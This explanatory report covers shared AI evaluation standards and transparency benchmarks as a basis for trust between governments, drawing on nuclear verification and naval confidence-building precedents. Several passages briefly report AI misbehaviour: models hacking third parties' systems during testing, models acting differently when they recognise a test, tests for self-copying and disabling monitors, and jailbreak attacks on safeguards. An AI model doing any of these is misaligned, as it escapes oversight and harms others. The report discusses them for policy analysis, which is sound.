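# Shared evaluation standards and transparency benchmarks as a basis for trust in cross-border AI cooperation

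## What are shared evaluation standards and transparency benchmarks?

Shared evaluation standards are agreed documents on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) models and report the results. Transparency benchmarks are scorecards or common reporting forms for what the models' developers disclose. Both have spread since 2023, when governments began to set up their own bodies for testing advanced AI. Plans for international cooperation usually combine them with small joint projects, in which testers from several countries examine the same model.

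A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, which people use nearly everywhere. An official in Nairobi or Canberra may need to know whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, or whether its safeguards still work when the user writes in Kiswahili. That official's country did not build the model and may have had no part in testing it. Often the only evidence available is a document by the developer. Some governments now run their own tests, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let US officials evaluate models before public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside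 vendors that companies select. But the government tests need the developer's consent, and any other government still gets the findings second-hand.

### Benchmarks, standards, scorecards and pilots

An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts several methods as evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and risk assessments for a particular field such as chemistry.

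The most familiar kind of evaluation uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent one, DualChem, which the American company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 expert-curated chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time; the best scored roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous each question was differed greatly from those of human experts, and the models mostly answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Scale did not publish the questions, because a model that has seen a test in training can score well on it without being any more capable. Withholding them is sound practice, but it leaves foreign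 governments unable to read the questions behind the scores.

An evaluation standard has no questions in it. It tells testers how to design, run, score or report a test, whichever benchmark they use. In July 2026 a group of government testing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), completed its first guidance of this kind. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, the document covers four matters:

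- how to define the aim of an evaluation and pick benchmarks that suit it;
- how to keep results comparable, both in the settings under which the model produces its answers and in the criteria for scoring them;
- how to improve capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects the model and not a clumsy tester;
- how to keep logs and find faults while a test is running.

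The guidance is voluntary and addressed mainly to testers outside government. A tester could apply all of it to DualChem, or to a benchmark in another language on another subject.

Transparency benchmarks measure what developers disclose rather than how well their models perform. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score companies on what they make public. In the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, developers answer a common questionnaire about their own practices. A company can do well on either with a model that performs badly or dangerously, because developers get credit for publishing their safety tests regardless of the results.

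A joint pilot is a trial run of cooperation. In the first one held by the Network's members, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes things up when it should be relying on a text it has been given. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and assessing Llama was secondary. NIST, the US government's measurement agency, presented the exercise as preparation for broader ones in its November 2024 fact sheet announcing the Network's launch. The main lesson of the exercise was that small differences in how testers worked could change the results.

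These categories overlap in practice. A pilot may run an existing benchmark under a draft standard, and the developer may then earn credit on a scorecard for publishing the results. The distinction still matters when a minister announces "common AI standards", because agreement on a reporting form commits a country to much less than agreement on how to test for chemical weapons risk.

### What is under test, and who runs it

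A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces a response. A system is the model together with what a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, input and output filters, search, the ability to run code, and an interface. The same model can refuse a request in one product and comply in another with weaker filters, so a model's score does not apply to every product built on it. Citizens and ministries mostly use systems, but testers have more experience with models. In early 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluators should test systems too, but they had no settled view on how, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore's institute has since proposed starting from the relevant risks, building realistic test environments around them, and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

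Access also differs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with enough computing hardware can download and run it. Institutes on three continents can therefore run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, on their own machines without going through Meta. A closed model stays on hardware that the developer controls. The developer decides who can use it and on what terms, and outsiders can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that found this access insufficient for many rigorous audits, which need some view of the model's internal workings. Open-weight models are therefore the easiest for a foreign government to check for itself, whoever made them.

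Developers test their own models before release. They know the models best and have complete access to them, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. A third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor the user of the model, but its work is not necessarily independent. For Adan and colleagues, independence means that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat tests, with enough institutional continuity to keep doing so over time. A laboratory that depends on free credits from the company it is testing could fail all of these conditions and still formally be a third party. Several leading companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but the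 caution in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to that promise.

### The bodies that do the work

Government AI institutes do most of the official testing of advanced AI. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes them as publicly funded research institutions that do basic technical research, produce guidance for industry and the public sector, and work with companies to test models before release. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. CSIS compares the role the institutes might play in future to that of the US agency that crash-tests cars and awards star ratings, which manufacturers use in advertising. The comparison is somewhat generous, because there is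 no agreed equivalent of a crash test for language models.

The institutes also have different powers. The EU's member body, the AI Office, works under a law, the AI Act, and had the task of drawing up codes of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Britain's institute depends on developers' cooperation for access to their models.

The American institute has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most documents on joint testing from then until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its place in government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials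 to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news website The Information that three of the centre's senior officials will report to the White House, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre has a role in a voluntary US framework for testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) before deployment. The White House finalised that framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An ally that wanted to align its own tests with the American ones would therefore have had trouble finding out what the American tests were.

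This report also refers often to three older organisations. The G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed a code of conduct for AI developers. CSIS notes that the code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but gives no technical definition of either word. An evaluation standard could fill that gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the code's reporting framework. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish formal technical standards that national standards bodies negotiate over years. These standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. China takes part in ISO/IEC but not in the G7 or the Network.

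### The Network and its change of name

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a network at a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked like possible members, but neither was on the final list. Kenya was unexpectedly included. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. Members agreed on four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

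China has never been a member of the network, so the main forum for testing leading AI models does not include the governments of both countries that build most of them. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted China's absence at the time, given that it had attended the Bletchley summit. China has since gained a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it grew out of efforts by a group of internationally connected policy figures in China, who wanted a body that could join global discussions of advanced AI risks and also fit the country's domestic politics.

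In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members replaced the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" with the current one, and Britain became coordinator. Membership did not change. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that the science of measurement had to keep up. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress".

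Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the purpose of American participation as advancing technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is much more pointed than the British language about bringing nations together, and it does not suggest that the forum will soon be open to China.

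Outsiders were the first to point out that the global AI safety network had dropped "safety" from its name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described this as the latest of several such changes. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute early in 2025, and the American institute dropped "safety" that June. NIST's consortium of outside organisations followed in 2026, to reflect what it called expanded goals including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). The paper *Position* (2026) adds that the international summits' titles changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but finds a common direction, away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation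 science* gives a milder interpretation, that the new name signals a longer-term interest in rigorous and comparable methods.

The Network's publications partly support the critics. In November 2024 its members issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The points of agreement they published in February 2026 concern good testing practice: clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty, and attention to different languages and cultures. The members listed as an open question whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Institutes can still test for catastrophic risks, and better methods would help them do so, but the members' agreement now covers how to measure more than which dangers to measure.

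*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a harsher judgement, that the Network has "frayed" because the United States withdrew from its joint testing commitments. The official record does not go that far. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, NIST wrote in February 2026 that the centre would stay active in the Network's discussions, and the UK AISI account of July 2026 still lists the United States as a member. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* treats continued membership as evidence against the European belief in a full American retreat, and advises Europeans to propose work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity without calling it "AI safety". However, membership and testing are separate commitments. The United States helped lead the first joint exercise in 2024, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the 2025 exercise on AI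 agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools).

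## How could a shared test help one government trust another?

Trust can mean confidence in a test result, in the tester, or in another government's intentions, and a government can fully trust a result without trusting the country that published it. Suppose Singapore's AI institute tells Canadian officials that a new model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. To rely on that finding, the officials need to believe that a second competent tester would find much the same, and that the institute is skilled and free to report bad news. If the model comes from a rival country, they also have to judge that government's intentions, because it might release a dangerous model anyway or have a more dangerous one that it never offered for testing.

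Advocates of shared testing expect it to make claims comparable, build working contacts and a common vocabulary, discourage bad faith, and calm fears that the other side is racing ahead unsafely. Comparable claims and working contacts would mostly help one government trust another's test results and testers. Discouraging bad faith and calming fears of a race would also help it trust the other's intentions, but there is less evidence that shared testing does either.

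### What a pass is worth

The easiest claim to defend is that a shared test makes results comparable. If one developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 90%, comparing the figures reveals little when each company wrote its own requests. Using the same requests and scoring removes that difficulty. Support for common standards crosses political lines. Chinese and Western experts contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which describes a fragmented global system and calls for widely accepted frameworks and standards as early as possible.

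But governments can agree on a flawed test. The more often dangerous models pass it, the less a pass should raise a government's confidence that a model is safe.

A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would pass 100 out of 1,000 dangerous models and 950 out of 1,000 safe ones. An official who knows only that one of these 2,000 models passed should be about 90% confident that it is safe (950 out of 1,050).

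Suppose some developers evade the test, perhaps by training their models on its questions, so that half of the dangerous models pass. The 950 safe models still pass, but so do 500 dangerous ones, and confidence that a passing model is safe falls to about 66%.

The odds that a model is safe after it passes the test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the share of safe models that pass to the share of dangerous models that pass. Evasion cuts that ratio from 9.5 to 1.9. A government's confidence after a pass also depends heavily on how likely it thought the model was to be safe before the test.

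| Belief that the model is safe before the test | After a pass, if 10% of dangerous models pass | After a pass, if 50% of dangerous models pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% |

With the evadable test, an ally who began 80% confident that the model was safe is fairly comfortable after a pass, while a rival who began at 20% still thinks it is probably dangerous. Eliminating false alarms on safe models would barely help, raising the 90% in the middle row to 91%. A failure is still informative, because even with evasion about 91% of the flagged models are dangerous. These rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to know because measuring how many dangerous models pass requires models that testers already know to be dangerous.

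A shared standard could give false comfort. If every institute uses the same questions, a developer has only one test to beat, and passes in five countries may be no stronger evidence than a pass in one. Passing two tests with independent errors, each as good as the unevaded one above, would raise a 50% prior to about 99%. But if whatever fools the test once fools it every time, the second run adds nothing. A minister who hears that five governments passed a model is unlikely to know whether the tests' errors were independent.

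One option is to share an evaluation standard but let testers vary the questions, which is roughly what the Network's guidance of July 2026 allows. This makes scores somewhat less comparable. Still, the alternative to a shared standard is often a document written by the developer, and nobody knows how many dangerous models would get past that. The risk of false comfort is a good reason for testers to publish how hard they tried to beat their own test, but a weaker reason to have no common test.

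### Confidence-building measures

The claims about contacts and disclosure are older than AI. Arms-control specialists use the term "confidence-building measures" for modest, usually voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce suspicion without a binding treaty. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, traces their rise to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their leaders. Arms control goes further by requiring states to give up certain weapons or ways of using them.

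The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a well-documented example of working contacts. The American and Soviet governments signed it in 1972 to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reported incidents through naval attachés, and met the other every year. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, by the naval historian Winkler (2022), describes how the arrangement continued despite tensions in 1980. In April of that year, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged six violations in eight days around a single American ship. The US Navy considered postponing the annual review, but a legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow.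 In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

At the 1980 meeting, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. They wanted the Americans to keep trusting them as counterparts, whatever the Americans thought of the government in Moscow, and to a fair degree the Americans did. One American delegate, quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. AI institutes might come to value their standing with one another in the same way, though that is a guess.

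The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past an American destroyer in the Baltic in April 2016, and CNAS notes that American and Chinese forces kept having incidents after similar agreements in 1998 and 2014. Navies could also watch what each other's ships did, while an AI testing institute that hears a foreign colleague describe a model's training cannot observe that training in a comparable way.

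Evidence that a shared vocabulary helps comes mainly from areas that lack one. CNAS attributes the weakness of international norms on cyber operations partly to disagreement over basic definitions and partly to some countries' wish to avoid limits. Common definitions wouldn't change that wish, but they would at least let technical people find out whether they disagree. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends adding more scientists to unofficial and semi-official US-China dialogues for much the same reason.

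Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) were early in proposing confidence-building measures for military AI, in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. CNAS added the idea of international standards for testing military AI systems, but also raised the objection that better testing would make an adversary's weapons more reliable. A government would have to decide whether it fears a rival's effective systems more than its faulty ones. In 2023, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop for companies, academics and think tanks that extended confidence-building measures to general-purpose models. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), recommend joint red-teaming, shared evaluations, incident reports and system cards, in which developers document a model's uses, limits and test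 results.

System cards are a fair test of the claim that disclosure makes bad faith riskier. A published statement commits whoever makes it, but partners will discount that party's next statement only if someone can show that the first was false. Shoker and colleagues concede that outsiders have difficulty checking a card, in part because it often describes the base model while the public gets a later version with more safety training. They add that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A common reporting form makes evasive answers easier to notice, since a blank stands out where everyone else gave a number, but it does not help anyone spot a false number.

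That requires verification, which means checking a claim without relying on the good faith of whoever makes it. Confidence-building measures are designed for two sides that would both like to avoid a misunderstanding. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume instead a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat. A government evaluating a rival's model, for instance to check that capabilities were advancing slowly, would need to know that it had been given the right model, that neither side could steal secrets in the process, and that the test worked. Most of the technical methods in their survey still needed years of research. In the calculation above, verification reduces the share of dangerous models that go undetected. A friendly workshop does not change that share, although it may raise a government's initial level of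 belief.

### Whether good results calm a rival

CNAS describes a plausible spiral in which countries field poorly tested AI systems because they fear others will do so first. Shared test results might slow this race, since each side should feel less pressure to cut corners if it could see that the other tests seriously and holds back models that fail.

Unfortunately, a test result can also show who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which risky moves speed up progress but accumulate danger for the player who makes them. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had to catch up. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may not behave like players in an experiment, but one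 could react similarly if a joint test showed that its rival's model was far better at finding software flaws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will also promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, governments would have the fewest test results to look at when they most needed them.

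*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine whether warning about a dangerous AI capability does more harm than good by spurring competitors. In the model, a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of such a capability can warn those who would have to defend against it. The warning also hints to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may bring forward its next investment. If the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk, because the laboratory would keep quiet if the added risk from the competitor's response outweighed the protection. Outside rewards can break this guarantee. In one equilibrium, a bigger subsidy for reporting produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to set off a burst of investment.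 The model concerns laboratories, but it suggests some caution about schemes that would reward disclosure with prestige or market access.

Whether rivals can share a test also depends partly on what it reveals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of technical cooperation by how far each could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden flaw. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification methods than on joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. Writing down agreed practice reveals little that the parties did not already know, whereas testing a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons can involve state secrets. Shoker and colleagues are less worried, because they regard safety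 research and performance research as separate. Bucknall and colleagues have a good counterexample in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also made models perform better.

The Open Skies Treaty suggests a way to limit what a shared test exposes. Its members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might report whether a model's safeguards held against an agreed set of attacks and leave out how capable the model was without them. The race objection is therefore a serious objection to publishing detailed capability scores, but a much weaker one to agreeing on how to test.

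### The Joint Verification Experiment

The closest precedent for a joint AI test between rivals involved nuclear explosions. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were complying, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

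The accusation came largely from a measurement error, as *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula fitted to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, but the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so an explosion of the same size looks larger there. The Americans had seen the problem in 1965, when the formula estimated an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 a review panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

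Officials also overstated the remaining uncertainty. They told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might well have been twice that size, but a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. Outside scientists objected, and *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) called the claims of cheating incorrect. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped fix the formula, but only upon ratification, so the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

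By then the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, but they disagreed about the method. Washington wanted CORRTEX, which times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable about ten metres from the device, and Moscow wanted seismic readings. The compromise permitted either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In August 1988 several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first explosion. CORRTEX reportedly measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic reading was 140. American officials said the test had complied. They were probably right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%, but they had not given the same benefit of the doubt to Soviet tests that seemed to exceed the limit. After the second explosion, in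 Kazakhstan that September, a presidential statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) said the experiments had shown that the American method was effective.

The experiment had some effect on what governments said and did. In February 1990, the annual American report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested that some tests exceeded the limit. The Senate consented unanimously to the treaty that September. Participants put more weight on the contact between scientists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as certain that the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures.

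Van der Vink and Paine are more critical, arguing that the delay was political because administrations that opposed further limits on testing used doubts about measurement to hold them off. Shortly after leaving office in 1988, a senior Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues welcomed time spent on CORRTEX because it made demands for a complete test ban easier to resist. The US government also declined to publish Soviet test data that Moscow was willing to release. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had sued for those data, so he was not a neutral observer. But the Pentagon official's testimony is hard to dismiss, and it shows that a government can use a joint test to look cooperative while changing very little.

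The James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Perhaps rivals test together only once they have begun to trust each other, and the test then gets credit for a change already under way. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that even a simulation exercise can be hard to organise where trust is low. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. A single experiment during a thaw cannot show how much of the later trust it produced.

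The order of events suggests that a joint test requires less trust than the agreement it supports. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. That was two years before the official experiment and four before ratification, and the Reagan administration was still accusing Moscow of violations. The naval reviews also continued through the worst tensions of the early 1980s. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar sequence for AI that starts with evaluations by national institutes, then moves through their network to monitored safeguards and eventually to inspections of data centres. The early steps require little of either side, but the later ones can take a long time to arrive. The Senate voted on the nuclear test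 limit sixteen years after it was signed.

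## What would a shared standard need to measure?

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists disagreed about instruments, but both accepted the kiloton as the unit. AI has no equivalent unit. A government may want to know what a model can do, how hard it is to get past its safeguards, how it tends to behave, or whether the company behind it is careful, and each question needs a different test.

### What governments might test

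Much of the concern about advanced AI is about dangerous capabilities. To test for these in chemistry or biology, an institute can give a model exam-style questions, as Scale did with DualChem, or ask experts to judge its help with a laboratory procedure. In a cyber test, the model tries to exploit software flaws or break into a simulated company network. A test for loss of human control might check whether a model can copy itself to another computer or disable a monitoring tool. Question sets are the most mature method because they are cheap to run and a computer can score them. Loss of control is harder to test for, and some of the more worrying evidence has come by accident. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties' systems during testing.

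Governments closely guard their tests of dangerous capabilities. Canada's AI institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but UK AISI's summary makes an exception for datasets on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The World Internet Conference experts noted in late 2025 that only a limited number of countries were exploring joint tests in these fields. An ally will probably receive the method and conclusion of such a test, but not the questions it used.

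Testers measure the strength of safeguards by attacking them, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. Officials can easily understand a cost in dollars, and an institute can publish it without publishing the attack.

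Safeguard tests are hard to standardise, however. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on a safety benchmark of that name, describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attacks from 8% to 78% by refining them in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so giving every model the same attacks would make some of them look safer than they are. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has a separate jailbreak benchmark. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the benchmark as a way to measure the gap between a model's safety in normal use and under attack. MLCommons had hoped to finish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed a draft, with results that did not name the models.

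Behavioural tendencies are what a model is inclined to do, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. A tester might run one scenario hundreds of times and count how often the model lies to its user or ignores an instruction to stop. The counts may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The Network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises testers to report any sign in a model's output that it has recognised the test. It adds that the absence of such signs does not prove the model was unaware, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Scenarios about lying contain fewer state secrets than questions about nerve agents, so governments have less reason to withhold them, but a developer could train a model on any scenario they publish.

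Testers give an AI agent a task with many steps, such as handling a customer's refund, then check the outcome, the steps that led to it, and whether the agent did what it claimed to have done. The methods are still unsettled. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a standard for agent reliability as work in progress, and the Network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. Governments seem fairly willing to share this work. Any country that wants its businesses to use agents needs similar tests, and several institutes have already tested agents together.

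A human uplift study directly measures how much a model helps its users. One group attempts a task with the model, another uses only a tool such as internet search, and the researchers compare the results. This shows whether a model would help a novice better than an exam does, since a model can answer chemistry questions correctly and still give advice that a beginner cannot follow. But these studies are slow because researchers have to recruit participants and sometimes find laboratory space, and the developer may release a stronger model before they finish. Governments could share the overall results, but the detailed protocol of a weapons study would be nearly as sensitive as a weapons dataset.

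An assessor can also examine the developer's risk management by reading documents and interviewing staff to find out who can stop a release, what test result would make them do so, and what happens after an incident. Governments can easily share this information because much of it is already public, but the companies wrote most of it. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that developers retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others scrutinise them. A common questionnaire would reduce that power a little, and independent checks on the answers would reduce it more.

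### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. MLCommons found a clear failure of it in a pilot test of models that read images. Testers paired pictures with questions, such as a bottle of bleach with "Should I drink this?" Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, and open ones up to 14%. But some of the open systems that seemed safe had misunderstood the request, so the test counted their misunderstanding as safety. *AILuminate* calls these systems "safe by accident". A more capable version might understand the question and give an unsafe answer.

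Tests of dangerous knowledge can understate what a model knows. Unless the tester records refusals separately, a model that refuses a chemistry question gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer. An official who reads the score as a measure of knowledge would then underestimate what the model could do once jailbroken.

AILuminate has a milder problem in its category for specialised advice, where raters accept medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it comes with a disclaimer and do not judge whether it is true. A response that gives a wrong dose can therefore pass if it also suggests seeing a doctor. This is defensible in a test of whether chatbots add warnings, and MLCommons openly excludes inaccurate medical advice from the benchmark's scope. But a health minister could easily take a good grade under "specialised advice" to mean that the advice was good.

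The Network advises testers to explain how their tasks relate to what they want to measure, and to consider human or AI baselines for comparison. It also warns that automatic scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily, which may be only a proxy for what testers want to measure. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity as well as reproducibility. Governments that rely on each other's results need both, because five institutes could get identical figures from the bleach test and all misinterpret them.

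### Thresholds and severity

A government needs a threshold for deciding when a valid test score is cause for alarm, and governments that want to act together need the same one. The best model in the DualChem tests answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but an official can't tell from that figure whether to become alarmed at 50%, 67% or 90%. The World Internet Conference experts list differing interpretations of safety thresholds among the obstacles to common rules. Some of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how test scores relate to real harm, which research could reduce. The rest is about how much risk a country will accept in return for the benefits of AI, and no measurement can settle that.

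Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests two ways to set a threshold where no universal standard exists. Testers can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs otherwise, and require a fix and a retest whenever one occurs. Or they can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems, or with people doing the same work. Zero tolerance seems right when the failure is helping with weapons, while comparison is more practical when a chatbot sometimes misstates a shop's opening hours.

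A severity scale, by contrast, lets governments describe how serious an event was in terms that other governments understand. The World Internet Conference experts propose a common international classification of AI risks, and in one line of an appendix they cite the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) as relevant experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced INES in 1990. In the scale's manual, the IAEA (2009) explains that accidents in the 1980s had drawn international media attention and created a need to communicate about radiation risks consistently across countries, much as earthquake scales do for earthquakes.

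INES has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to stop a single fault from causing an accident. The IAEA says almost 80 countries have appointed national INES officers, and it encourages them to share information on events at level 2 and above. Authorities elsewhere can use the same terms with their own public. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, for example, describes levels 1 to 3 as "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 as "accidents".

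The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) would be a poor guide to grading AI models. It rates events that have already happened, but a model test should warn of harm before it occurs. Radiation doses can be measured in physical units, while fraud, a disabled hospital network and a leaked recipe for a toxin have no common unit. Even with physical units, rating an accident takes time and judgement. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later.

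The scale is a better model for reporting AI incidents, mainly because an event can receive a rating for a failure of defence in depth even if it hurt nobody. The hacking that Taylor describes would meet this criterion, because an AI model under test had reached systems that belonged to someone else. Other governments would want to know how serious the containment failure was, whatever the damage.

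### AILuminate as a worked case

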